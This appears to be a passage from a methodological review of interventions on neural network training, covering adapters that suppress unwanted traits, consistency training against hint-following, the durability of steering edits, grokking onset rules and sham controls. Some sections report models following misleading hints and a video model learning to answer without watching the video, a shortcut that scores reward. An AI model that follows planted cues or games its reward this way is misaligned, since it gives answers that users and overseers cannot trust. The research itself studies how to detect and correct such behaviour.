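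*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared preventative steering with concept ablation in nine setups where the training data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one setup, the model had to learn to answer in French from examples of dangerous sports advice, which tend to make models harmful more generally. On average, preventative steering gave a better balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, although results varied greatly between setups.

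Their own method replaces the vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait and freeze it, train a second adapter on the task with the first attached, and then discard the first. They used two controls to test whether the first adapter's content mattered. A random adapter with the same weight norm gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning in every setup. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait in several setups, but by less than the matching adapter did.

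The random adapter makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would be enough. The unrelated adapter raises a different problem, because it did not supply the unwanted trait and so should not have reduced the need to learn it. Riché and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to show the trait only when the adapter was present. A behaviour that disappears when researchers remove an intervention may therefore still be in the weights and could return under similar conditions.

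### Adapting around an intact mechanism

Training can also correct a behaviour while leaving the mechanism behind it largely intact. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied models that change their answers to multiple-choice questions because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". A few attention heads carry the hint to the answer, some by attending to the suggested letter and others by passing its effect on to the output.

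Gupta and colleagues trained a Gemma model and a Llama model with four methods that reward giving the same answer with and without a hint. The methods compare the models' output text, internal activations, attention patterns, or rates of choosing the answer the hint suggests. All four made the models follow wrong hints less often. In Gemma, the rate fell from 49% to between 9% and 26%.

Resetting the circuit's heads to the values they had without the hint corrected 60–91% of the errors that hints still caused after training, depending on the model and method. The same reset corrected 82% of such errors in the original Gemma and 65% in the original Llama. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The circuit could therefore still carry a hint to the answer, although this test covers only the questions on which training had failed to correct the model.

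They then copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For the methods that match activations or attention patterns, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49–73% of the correction, while copying the layers after the circuit reproduced no more than 8%. Matching output text gave a similar result in Gemma, but in Llama the later layers reproduced a quarter of the correction. The swap couldn't test the fourth method, which also changed weights outside attention.

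Most of the correction thus seems to happen upstream, at least for the methods that match activations or attention. Training always placed the hint before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, these two methods removed less than a tenth of the hint-following, which fits this interpretation because the circuit could still transmit a hint that the upstream changes did not block.

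Conversely, a behaviour can return while the imposed change stays in place. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to strengthen a direction associated with brief answers, then fine-tuned them on general instruction data. The edit shortened the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and fine-tuning lengthened it to 68.6. In one model, SOLAR, the edit shortened answers from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, and fine-tuning lengthened them to 128.2. Yet across all the experiments, which included a second edit that weakened refusals, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of an edit.

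A researcher who checked only the weights would have concluded that the intervention on SOLAR was still working. However, for the brevity result, Glass and colleagues do not report how the same fine-tuning affected the length of unedited models' answers. If it normally makes SOLAR's answers much longer, the edit may still have been shortening them. They did run this control for refusals, which also partly returned, and found that fine-tuning changed the unedited models much less on average than the edited ones.

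### Temporary and permanent changes in biology

Biologists face the same problem when a temporary manipulation and a permanent one give different results. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) studied the zebrafish gene *egfl7* in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*. Fish with a mutation in the gene had no obvious defects, but fish given a reagent that reduced the gene's product (a knockdown) had severely malformed blood vessels. Related genes called Emilins, which could make up for the loss, had become more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes a similar case with a muscle gene.

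A difference between a mutant and a knockdown does not always mean that the mutant has compensated, because knockdown reagents can also affect genes other than their target (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017, *Genetic compensation*). The rise in the Emilins is important evidence of compensation because it identifies a possible substitute, as finding a backup circuit would in a neural network.

Temporarily manipulating a brain region can exaggerate its role. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how Bence Ölveczky and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. The rats could no longer do this when a drug temporarily silenced part of their motor cortex, but they regained the skill after permanent damage to the same area. The group's songbird experiments suggest a likely reason. Suddenly silencing one song area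 disrupted activity in a second area that depends on it, but after a permanent lesion, both the second area's activity and the song recovered within days.

Checkpoint ablation resembles the temporary manipulation, since the rest of the network has no chance to adapt. An intervention throughout training resembles the permanent one. When their results differ, the ablation may have caused wider disruption, or the network may have compensated during the intervened training run. We can't determine which from the difference alone.

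### Measuring with the change on, off and after more training

To measure compensation, researchers can test both the baseline and the intervened network with the change on and off. With an offset of 0.5, the quadratic model gives:

| | Offset off | Offset on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Network trained with the offset | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Turning on the offset in the baseline network immediately raises the total by 0.5. In a network trained with the offset, the total is only 0.125 above the baseline's normal value, so training has compensated for 75% of the change.

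Testing the intervened network with the change on shows how well it performs under the conditions it trained in. If it performs normally, researchers should also test the baseline network with the same change on. A large immediate effect that disappears with training is evidence of compensation, while no immediate effect suggests that there was little to compensate for.

Testing the network with the change off shows what the weights have learned to offset, but the network did not train that way, so some of the effect may come from the mismatch. We can estimate how much by training with a sham vector of the same length and then removing it.

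Further training without the change tests whether the adaptation lasts. Suppose the networks in the table continue training on the same examples with no offset, and *r* now resists movement away from their current values. The intervened network goes from 0.375 to 0.844, and the baseline goes from 0.75 to 0.938. The gap shrinks from 0.375 to 0.094. Because the baseline also moves, it needs the same extra training for a fair comparison.

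Gupta and colleagues found that after 125 steps of training on ordinary instructions, the Gemma models had lost 19–45% of their improvement in resisting hints. But the original model also followed hints more after the same training. When the researchers subtracted that increase, the remaining loss was within the variation between seeds for every method.

Penalties and masked losses don't directly alter the network's computation, so researchers can't switch them off in the finished network. They have to remove the penalty or mask and continue training, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT. The quadratic model doesn't predict the rebound in grammatical attention that followed their brief penalty. In that model, a penalty proportional to *a* would lower the learned value, and removing it would only let that value rise towards the baseline's.

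## Deciding when a transition begins and lining up two runs

When Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention for only 3,000 steps, it appeared sooner than in ordinary training. A different rule for when the transition begins can shrink a lead like this, remove it or turn it into a delay.

### Three kinds of onset rule

Chen and colleagues looked for the sharpest bend in a curve. If *f*(*t*) is the score at step *t* and Δ is a chosen interval, the onset is the step that maximises

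[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

which is the gain over the next interval minus the gain over the last one. For a falling curve such as the loss, the sign has to be reversed, or the rule will pick the end of the drop instead of its beginning.

This rule picks an onset for every curve, even a flat one with some noise. If each score has an independent measurement error with standard deviation σ, the error in the expression above has a standard deviation of √6 × σ, or about 2.4σ, so a small bend is weak evidence of an onset. Chen and colleagues saw no clear onset in the models with grammatical attention suppressed throughout, so they sensibly marked none, using their own judgement rather than the formula.

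Aoyama and Wilcox instead dated their transitions from the first checkpoint *c* at which a score exceeds a fixed threshold *q*:

onset = min{*c* : *f*(*c*) > *q*}.

They chose this rule because small fluctuations affect it less. But a single noisy score can still cross the threshold, so many recent grokking studies require the crossing to last. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* requires at least 95% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% at three in a row, because accuracy can cross the threshold repeatedly when the learning rate is high. How long the crossing must last depends on how often researchers evaluate the network. Three evaluations span 100 steps if they are 50 steps apart and 400 if they are 200 apart, so both runs need the same schedule.

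### One pair of curves, several answers

Suppose two runs both have a flat accuracy of 0.10 before step 5,000 and then develop as follows:

| Step | Baseline run | Intervened run |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 7,000 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 9,000 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 11,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 12,000 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

At step 8,000, the baseline gains 0.25 over the next 1,000 steps after gaining 0.08 over the last 1,000. The difference of 0.17 is its sharpest bend. The intervened run's sharpest bend is at step 6,000, where the difference is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. Other rules give different results:

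| Rule | Baseline onset | Intervened onset | Apparent effect of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpest bend over 1,000 steps | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 steps earlier |
| Sharpest bend over 3,000 steps | 7,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 steps earlier |
| Accuracy of at least 0.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Accuracy of at least 0.9 | 11,000 | After 12,000 | More than 1,000 steps later |

With the wider interval, the baseline's bend is 0.61 at step 7,000 and 0.60 at step 8,000, so a tiny measurement error could move its onset to step 8,000. The tie at 0.5 comes from the checkpoint spacing. If we draw straight lines between the scores, the baseline crosses 0.5 at about step 9,170 and the intervened run at step 9,800.

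The rules disagree because the intervention changed the shape of the curve. The intervened run starts improving earlier but improves more slowly. The two curves cross at an accuracy of about 0.40, so the intervened run reaches lower thresholds first and the baseline reaches higher ones first. Reporting the start and the steepness separately is more informative. The rise from 0.2 to 0.6 takes 2,000 steps in the baseline and 4,000 in the intervened run.

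Setting the threshold halfway to each run's own final score doesn't solve the problem. The halfway points are 0.525 and 0.39, which give onsets at steps 10,000 and 9,000. But the intervened run was still improving at step 12,000, so its onset would change if it trained longer.

Researchers should choose the rule before they see the intervened runs. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes a cut-off, chosen afterwards, that separates grokking from early generalisation. The cut-off falls in a clear gap between two groups of runs, with average onsets of about 1,530 and 3,400 steps, so its exact position would matter only if an intervention produced onsets inside the gap.

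### Gaps between checkpoints

A checkpoint only shows that a transition happened at some point since the previous one. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the measured delay is 1,000 steps, the true delay could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 2,000 steps.

Many public checkpoints are much further apart. In OLMo, one of the three language models that Xu studied, the share of attention heads attending mainly to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens. Xu calls this a sharp transition and contrasts it with gradual rises in the other models, but a steady rise over those 147 billion tokens would give the same two percentages. In OLMoE, induction heads were already present at the earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so the public checkpoints show only that they had formed by then.

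### Crossing a threshold and falling back

If the accuracy threshold is high, the measured start of a transition can also reflect later instability. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition with many seeds. When they dated grokking from 99% accuracy, onset averaged 3,430 steps for 20 seeds and 27,840 for the other nine. At a 95% threshold, all 29 had onsets between 2,040 and 4,240 steps.

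The nine slow seeds generalised at about the same time as the others, but their weight norm then fell too far and grew back, so they took longer to reach 99%. An intervention that prevented only this disturbance would seem to make grokking about eight times faster in those seeds under the 99% rule, but would have little effect under the 95% rule.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, compared a standard small transformer with one that had several changes, including rescaling its internal vectors to length one. They trained 25 two-layer models of each kind for 50,000 epochs. All 50 exceeded 95% test accuracy, the altered models after an average of 1,608 epochs and the standard ones after 18,368. Accuracy later fell back to 95% or below in seven altered models and 22 standard ones, but when training ended, 20 altered models and 23 standard ones were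 above 95%.

The altered models were much faster, but they clearly did not gain as much in final reliability, and the difference in final counts could easily be due to chance. Hampton and colleagues recommend specifying two outcomes in advance, the first crossing and either sustained or final accuracy.

### Choosing a clock

Researchers also need a common measure of training progress to line up the two runs. They usually use training steps, which work well if the intervention leaves the batch size and optimiser settings unchanged. If it changes the batch size, steps and tokens can give opposite answers about which run began the transition earlier. Under the earlier formula for induction heads, for example, a larger batch makes them begin to form after fewer steps but more tokens.

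When part of the loss is masked, a model reads more tokens than it is trained to predict. By step 19,900, the HAPAX model had trained on as many predictions as the ordinary model had by about step 13,600. Comparing the two models at the same step therefore mixes the effect of the mask with the effect of training on fewer predictions.

In grokking, much depends on the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. Truong and colleagues therefore measured time after memorisation as

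τ = 2ηλ(*t* − *t*(memorised)).

On this clock, the weight norms of runs with different settings shrank along roughly the same curve. The clock is useful for testing whether an intervention does more than speed up or slow down weight decay. But on this clock, halving the learning rate would appear to have almost no effect, even though generalisation would take about twice as many steps.

Measuring the delay from memorisation causes another problem if the intervention changes when the model memorises. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the number of epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy. Suppose a baseline memorises at epoch 200 and generalises at epoch 5,000, while an intervened run memorises at epoch 3,000 and generalises at epoch 6,000. The delay falls from 4,800 epochs to 3,000, although the intervened run generalised later.

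Researchers can also line up runs at equal loss, as in the earlier comparison of BERT models. They must measure the loss on the same held-out text and leave out any added penalty. Even then, the slower run gets extra training. The BERT models with suppressed grammatical attention had about 200,000 more steps to learn grammar some other way, which makes their lower grammar scores more striking. Matching runs by loss works poorly for grokking because loss can stay almost flat while the network is developing a general method.

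A transition looks sharper when it is plotted against a measure of training progress that barely changes during the transition. To check for this, Chen and colleagues replotted their BERT curves against the weight norm, the distance from the initial weights, and the total distance the weights had travelled. The transitions were still abrupt. These measures are less suitable for comparing an intervened run with a baseline. The weight norm often rises and then falls, so the same value can occur twice in a run, and if researchers hold the norm fixed, it can't track progress at all.

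If researchers lift an intervention partway through training, they can also count steps from the point where they lifted it. Suppose two BERT models are trained with a penalty that is removed at step 3,000 for the first and step 50,000 for the second. At step 100,000, the first has trained for 97,000 steps without the penalty and the second for only 50,000. Measuring each model 50,000 steps after the penalty is removed makes those periods equal, but the first model then has 53,000 total training steps and the second has 100,000. Chen and colleagues reported both comparisons, which is the best solution when neither is fair by itself.

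### Runs that end before the transition

Leaving out censored runs makes a transition look earlier than it was. In the one-layer experiments of Hampton and colleagues, only eight of the 25 standard models exceeded 95% accuracy within 50,000 epochs, at an average of 37,350. The other 17 would have taken longer, if they ever succeeded. Hampton and colleagues also report a restricted mean, which counts each censored run as 50,000:

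(8 × 37,350 + 17 × 50,000)/25 = 45,952.

Leaving out censored runs can reverse a comparison. In one of their other setups, nine of ten runs succeeded, after an average of 911 epochs, while in another all ten succeeded, after an average of 2,760. The first setup looks faster if we ignore the failed run, but its restricted mean is 5,820 epochs, about twice that of the second.

However, the restricted mean depends on the budget. With a budget of 10,000 epochs, the first setup's restricted mean would be 1,820, and that setup would look faster again. A typical run is faster in the first setup, but one run in ten failed, and neither average shows both facts.

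A survival curve shows the estimated share of runs that have not yet made the transition at each point in training. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* plots its results this way. If all runs have the same budget, the curve is a simple count. If some stop early, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to logic-solving programs stopped before they finish:

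*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ).

The product covers every onset time up to *t*. For each onset time, *d*ⱼ is the number of runs with an onset at that time, and *n*ⱼ is the number of runs that were still training just before it and had not yet begun a transition.

Suppose three of six runs have onsets at steps 4,000, 6,000 and 9,000. Another crashes at step 7,000, and two reach the limit of 10,000 without a transition. The estimate at the end is

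(1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/3) = 0.44.

The crashed run counts up to the point where it crashed. Leaving it out entirely would give 0.40, and treating it as if it had reached step 10,000 without a transition would give 0.50.

The method assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to when its transition would have come. A statistical test can't confirm this assumption (*Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis*, 2020). It holds when a power cut ends the run, but not when someone stops the run because its curve looks hopeless or when a strong penalty makes it crash.

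Some researchers avoid unclear onsets by selecting baselines with clear transitions. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes a pool of 1,000 baseline runs, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Of those, 105 also had a long plateau and a clear, concentrated transition. To avoid hand-picking, the experimenters took the first 30 of these in seed order and started altered runs from them. The comparisons are fair for those baselines, but only about a tenth of the runs that this setup produces are like them.

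### When the intervened run has no transition

If the baseline's onset is at step 8,000 and the intervened run reaches step 20,000 without one, the delay for that pair is more than 12,000 steps. If either the structure or the ability has no onset in the intervened run, we can't measure the time between their onsets in that run.

Researchers can still compare scores at fixed points, such as 5,000 steps after the transition begins in the baseline run. They should also check whether the intervened run was still improving when training stopped, because a slow rise suggests that the intervention delayed the transition, while a flat curve is better evidence that it blocked the transition.

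A run can also gain the ability without a sharp change. In the earlier example, the intervened run's accuracy never rose by more than 0.10 in 1,000 steps, while the baseline's rose by as much as 0.30. We can use a threshold to find when the intervened run reached a given accuracy, but not to establish that a phase transition took place. Comparing the largest gain in each run would show whether the intervention removed the jump or only moved it.

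### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many abrupt abilities in language models result from the choice of metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the underlying probability improves smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, the score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

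Their argument was about models of increasing size, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. It can also exaggerate the effect of an intervention. If *p* is 0.9 in the baseline and 0.8 in the intervened run, the scores are 35% and 11%, so a modest difference in *p* looks as if the intervention had almost blocked the ability.

Later work has found jumps that appear under more than one metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that three measures of performance on two sets of multiple-choice exams improved markedly once the training loss fell below a certain level: accuracy, the probability given to the right choice, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). The Brier score had already been improving before that point, so its change was less abrupt.

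Chen and colleagues replaced grammar accuracy with a continuous score, *p*/(*p* + *p*′), where *p* and *p*′ are the model's probabilities for the acceptable and unacceptable versions. They also measured how much attention the grammatically related word received, instead of whether it received the most. Both transitions remained clear. Zhao and colleagues measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and their seeds still fell into separate groups. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

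Continuous metrics can mislead too, because an average can hide jumps that happen at different times. In the BERT models with suppressed grammatical attention, the overall loss fell smoothly after its early drop, while predictions from shorter and shorter passages improved in separate jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that mixing easy and hard questions can instead create an apparent threshold. Researchers should therefore plot a continuous score for each type of question in both runs before comparing onsets.

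### Starting the same penalty before, at and after onset

Experiments on the timing of an intervention depend on the onset rule because it determines which runs count as early or late. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Zekun Xu, 2026) examines a video model with 8 billion parameters that was rewarded for answering multiple-choice questions correctly. To test whether the model was following the video, Zekun Xu shuffled the frames for 640 questions about the order of events and recorded how often the answer stayed the same.

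Without a penalty, this share stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16. It then rose to about 0.91 as the model learned to answer without following the order of events. It rose at nearly the same steps in two seeds, and Zekun Xu read an onset window of steps 16 to 24 from the curves.

Zekun Xu then resumed training for 50 more steps from checkpoints before, during and after the rise, and reduced the reward whenever a correct answer stayed the same after shuffling. The share fell to 0.60 in the early run and to between 0.74 and 0.78 in the middle run. In the late run, it stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88. Zekun Xu concludes that the critical window for intervening is before and around onset.

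The evidence for that window is weaker than it looks from the final figures. The early run would have started at about 0.76 and fallen by 0.16, while the late run would have started at about 0.91 and fallen by as much as 0.13. More than half of the final gap between them was probably there before the penalty began. Each starting time also had only one run.

Another run fits the conclusion poorly. When Zekun Xu applied the same penalty from the first step, it did not prevent the shortcut. The share rose to about 0.89, then fell to about 0.67 later in the 150-step run. This fall suggests that 50 steps may have been too few for the penalty to reverse the shortcut in the late run.

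The labels "before" and "after" also depend on the onset rule. A penalty that starts at step 20 comes after the onset if the onset is the first bend, near step 16, but before it if the onset is the first score above 0.9, near step 24. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could move a run from one group to the other.

A better design would apply a fixed rule to one set of baseline seeds, use the result to choose the starting steps, and test the penalty on other seeds. Plotting the outcome against many starting steps would show whether the penalty's effect drops suddenly near the onset or declines gradually.

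Watching each run and starting the penalty as soon as the onset appears would not work. The bend rule needs a score from one interval later, and confirming a sustained crossing takes several more evaluations. In the video model, the whole rise took about eight steps, so it could be over before either rule detected it.

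## Side effects of training interventions and the sham controls that expose them

Even with a fair rule for dating a transition, a delay in the intervened run may be unrelated to the target mechanism. A penalty on one attention pattern also changes the size of the weights and redirects part of every update, and either change can slow learning. To find out how much of the delay comes from these side effects, researchers train additional networks with interventions that reproduce them without targeting the mechanism.

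### What else an intervention changes

| Side effect | How an intervention can cause it | Why it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | An added loss term pushes the weights outwards | Without normalisation layers, a higher norm can greatly delay grokking |
| Gradient size | A penalty adds a large gradient of its own | The ordinary loss gets a smaller share of each update |
| Optimiser state | Gradients change suddenly when the intervention starts or stops | The optimiser takes steps of the wrong size for a while |
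| Number of supervised tokens | A mask or filter removes part of the data | The network gets less training signal for everything |
| Usable capacity | Researchers switch off heads, or an added task occupies them | Less of the network is free to learn the ability |
| Logit scale | Larger weights produce larger logits | Memorised examples stop producing useful gradients |

The effects on gradients depend on the optimiser. Most grokking experiments use AdamW, which changes each weight by

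step = η*m*/√*v*,

where η is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of the gradient and *v* is a running average of its square. AdamW applies weight decay separately. If an intervention halves every gradient, *m* and √*v* both halve, and the steps soon return to their normal size. A uniform change in gradient size therefore has little effect.

Changing the mixture of gradients does matter. Suppose a penalty makes the total gradient on one weight ten times as large. The step stays about the same size, but the ordinary loss supplies only a tenth of it. When researchers remove the penalty, *v* is still about 100 times its usual value, so the first steps on that weight are about a tenth of their normal size. If the contribution of past gradients to *v* shrinks by 2% at each step, as in many grokking experiments, *v* takes about 230 steps to fall to twice its usual value. If it shrinks by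 0.1%, another common setting, this takes about 4,600 steps.

### Sham interventions and replayed trajectories

A sham intervention has the same form and strength as the real one but lacks its targeted content, like the random mask in the HAPAX experiment. Writing each term for the average outcome of a group of runs, we can split the total effect into two parts:

real − baseline = (real − sham) + (sham − baseline).

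The first part measures the effect of the content, provided that the real intervention has the same side effects as the sham. The second part measures those side effects.

A replayed-trajectory control forces a plain run to follow the values of a side variable, such as the weight norm, recorded in an intervened run. If the plain run shows the same delay as the intervened run, that variable is enough to explain the delay.

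Sham and replay controls both test whether the intervention affects the ability only through the target mechanism, which is the second premise of the argument from a missing ability. A sham tests this for many side effects together, without identifying which of them matter, while a replay tests it for one named variable. Neither can show that the intervention changed its target. That is the first premise, and testing it requires a manipulation check.

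### Grouping examples by sum, by difference or at random

Gunner Levi Howe's *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* uses both controls. It tests whether grokking is slow because the network needs time to develop representations that suit the task. If so, encouraging the network to form similar representations of examples that share an answer should make it generalise sooner.

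Howe trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97. For each training example *i*, the added loss was

ℓᵢ = −(1/*n*) Σ log [exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*_q/0.1) / Σ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₐ/0.1)].

Here *z* is a unit vector that the training code computes from the network's final representation of an example. The outer sum covers the *n* other examples *q* in the same group as *i*, and the inner sum covers every other training example *a*. The loss is low when the vectors within a group point the same way and those of different groups do not. Howe multiplied this loss by a strength λ of 0.1, 0.3 or 1 before adding it to the ordinary loss.

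The conditions differed only in their grouping. Grouping by sum puts 3 + 5 with 90 + 15, because both equal 8 modulo 97. Grouping by difference puts 3 + 5 with 10 + 12, because in both sums the first number is 2 less than the second. For the random grouping, Howe shuffled the answers once at the start and used them as group labels, which kept the group sizes the same.

| Training condition | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs | Fastest run (epochs) |
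|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Grouped by sum | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Grouped by difference | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Grouped at random | 0 of 20 | None |
| Ordinary loss, with the weight norm replayed from a sum-grouped run | 0 of 15 | None |

If the choice between sum and random groups made no difference, the probability of a gap this large would be about one in eight million. That calculation treats the runs as independent. They share seeds, but the gap is far too large for this to matter.

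### Why one sham was not enough

A random grouping is a harsh sham control because it has no pattern, and the network can satisfy the added loss only by memorising which examples belong together. At the highest strength, the network took 10,000 to 15,000 epochs to fit the training examples, instead of a few hundred. The failure to generalise might therefore come from having to memorise meaningless groups.

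The difference grouping removes this burden, because a network can learn subtraction as a general rule. It is also wrong for addition. A sum and a difference together determine both numbers, so the difference grouping always puts different examples with the same answer in different groups, and the added loss pushes them apart. Yet 14 of 15 runs with this grouping generalised, so conflict with the right grouping can't be what stopped the random runs from generalising.

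Howe explains the result by the features that each grouping needs. For a frequency *w*,

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,

cos *w*(*a* − *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* + sin *wa* sin *wb*.

The rules for addition and for grouping by difference use the same waves for the separate numbers and differ only in a sign, so learning the second gives the network features it can also use for the first.

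If this explanation is right, a learnable grouping built from other features should behave like the random one. Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, tested this by grouping numbers by tens, so that 31 + 47 went with 38 + 42. The groups were almost the same size as before, but waves represent them poorly. Only one of 15 runs generalised. Several of the others had reached substantial test accuracy when training ended, so this grouping probably delayed generalisation for a very long time rather than blocking it permanently.

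Together, the three shams are good evidence that the content of the groups matters, at least in this small network. If the random sham had been the only one, any wrong grouping might have seemed enough to prevent generalisation.

### Whether a network generalises and when

The difference grouping also separated whether a run generalises from how early it does. Its runs generalised at least as often as the sum-grouped runs, but not early. At each strength, the median run took between 1.06 and 1.33 times as long as the baseline with the same seed. For sum-grouped runs at λ = 1, the median ratio was 0.80 and the lowest was 0.36.

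The evidence for that speed-up is weaker than the evidence about whether networks generalise. At λ = 1, six of ten sum-grouped runs were faster than their baselines, but if each run were equally likely to be faster or slower, at least six would be faster 38% of the time. At the two lower strengths, the median run was slower than its baseline. Eight of the 30 sum-grouped runs also failed to generalise within the budget, while every ordinary run succeeded. Howe suspected that a side effect was hiding the benefit of the right grouping.

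### Replaying the weight norm

The added loss raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To test whether this caused the early generalisation in some runs, Howe replayed the recorded norms in 15 plain networks. None of them generalised, including the one given the norm from a run that had generalised in 9,800 epochs, twice as fast as its baseline. The higher norm alone therefore can't explain the benefit.

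But the plain networks failed differently. Their logits grew to about 10,000, and their average confidence exceeded 99%. Networks with the added loss had confidence of only 60–70% at similar norms, whether their groups were right or random. The added loss evidently kept the logits small, which prevented the softmax saturation that stops learning. The networks with random groups also avoided saturation but never generalised, so avoiding saturation is not enough for generalisation.

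Matching the norm therefore changed the scale of the logits. In this network, information about the two numbers passes through at least four weight matrices before reaching the output, so doubling every weight multiplies each contribution to the logits by at least 2⁴ = 16, even if attention stays the same. The replay also matches only the total norm, because it rescales all the weights by the same factor, while the added loss can enlarge some layers much more than others.

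Howe revealed another weakness in the replay by training plain networks at a range of fixed norms. At a norm of about 65, none of them generalised within 50,000 epochs, so plain networks at norms above 100 had no realistic chance of generalising. Their failure shows that raising the norm doesn't help a plain network, but it doesn't show how much the norm matters when the added loss is present.

### Removing the side effect from the intervened run

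Researchers can also run the replay in the other direction, keeping the added loss but making the network's norm follow the baseline's. Howe did this with the sum grouping at λ = 1, and all ten runs generalised. The median run was 6.6 times as fast as its baseline, compared with 1.25 times when the norm was free to change, so the increase in norm had been offsetting most of the speed-up.

Holding the norm at a constant 45 worked even better, producing the 8.6-fold median speed-up mentioned earlier. Another method weakened the added loss whenever the norm rose too far. It kept the median norm at 57, close to the replay's 56, but the speed-up was only 2.8-fold. Matching the median norm is therefore not enough to make two runs comparable, although the weaker added loss could explain part of the difference.

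Howe's first paper did not test plain networks, those without the added loss, at a norm held at 45. In the second paper, they generalised about as fast at that norm as networks with the added loss, so Howe now attributes the speed to clamping the norm. At higher norms, each increase of 10 slowed plain networks by a factor of at least 31, but slowed networks with the added loss by a factor of only 1.22. Below a norm of about 35 to 40, networks with the added loss generalised more slowly than plain ones.

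In these experiments, then, the right grouping helps mainly by letting the network generalise at norms where ordinary training is extremely slow. The exact factors are uncertain because Howe trained only three networks at each norm. Still, running the missing combination would have corrected the first paper's account of the speed-up at once. A researcher who adds a loss and clamps a side variable needs four groups of runs: with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

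Using less of the correct grouping also worked well. One experiment grouped only swapped pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Only 31% of training examples had their swapped counterpart in the training set, yet all 15 runs generalised, at a median of 2.7 times the baseline speed. The median peak norm was 103, compared with 130 for the full sum grouping. In another experiment, Howe applied the full grouping for only the first 2,000 epochs. All ten runs generalised, again 2.7 times as fast, while two of the ten runs that kept the added loss throughout did not. Less exposure probably helped because the side effect had less time to build up.

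### Mixing representations

In the spectral-entropy study, Truong and colleagues wanted to stop a network's representations from concentrating in a few directions. At every step, they replaced each example's final representation *z*ᵢ with

0.9*z*ᵢ + 0.1*z*ⱼ,

where *j* is a neighbouring example in the batch. As described earlier, this delayed grokking by 5,020 steps, or by 8,304 when they also matched the baseline's weight norm, so weight size is unlikely to be the cause. Two of the 30 norm-matched runs never generalised, and if the reported average covers only the other 28, the delay is an underestimate. Counting the two as 50,000 steps, the length of the runs, raises it to about 10,100.

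Truong and colleagues list three side effects that they did not rule out. Mixing may alter the gradients that flow back through the representations, change AdamW's running average of squared gradients, or interact with the softmax in the attention layer.

Mixing two representations creates a serious problem because the loss on each example also trains the other's representation. Each representation gets 0.9 times the gradient from its own example plus 0.1 times the gradient from a neighbour, whose answer is usually different. This conflicting signal could delay learning even if concentration played no part.

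The spectral entropy depends on how the variance of the representations is shared among directions. If neighbouring examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves the shares unchanged. Mixing can therefore prevent concentration only by changing what the network learns, and anything else that slowed learning might also keep the representations spread out.

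A useful sham would mix each representation with one from another example that has the same answer. This would keep the mixing but remove most of the conflict between answers. If the delay disappeared, the conflict would be a more likely cause than mixing in general.

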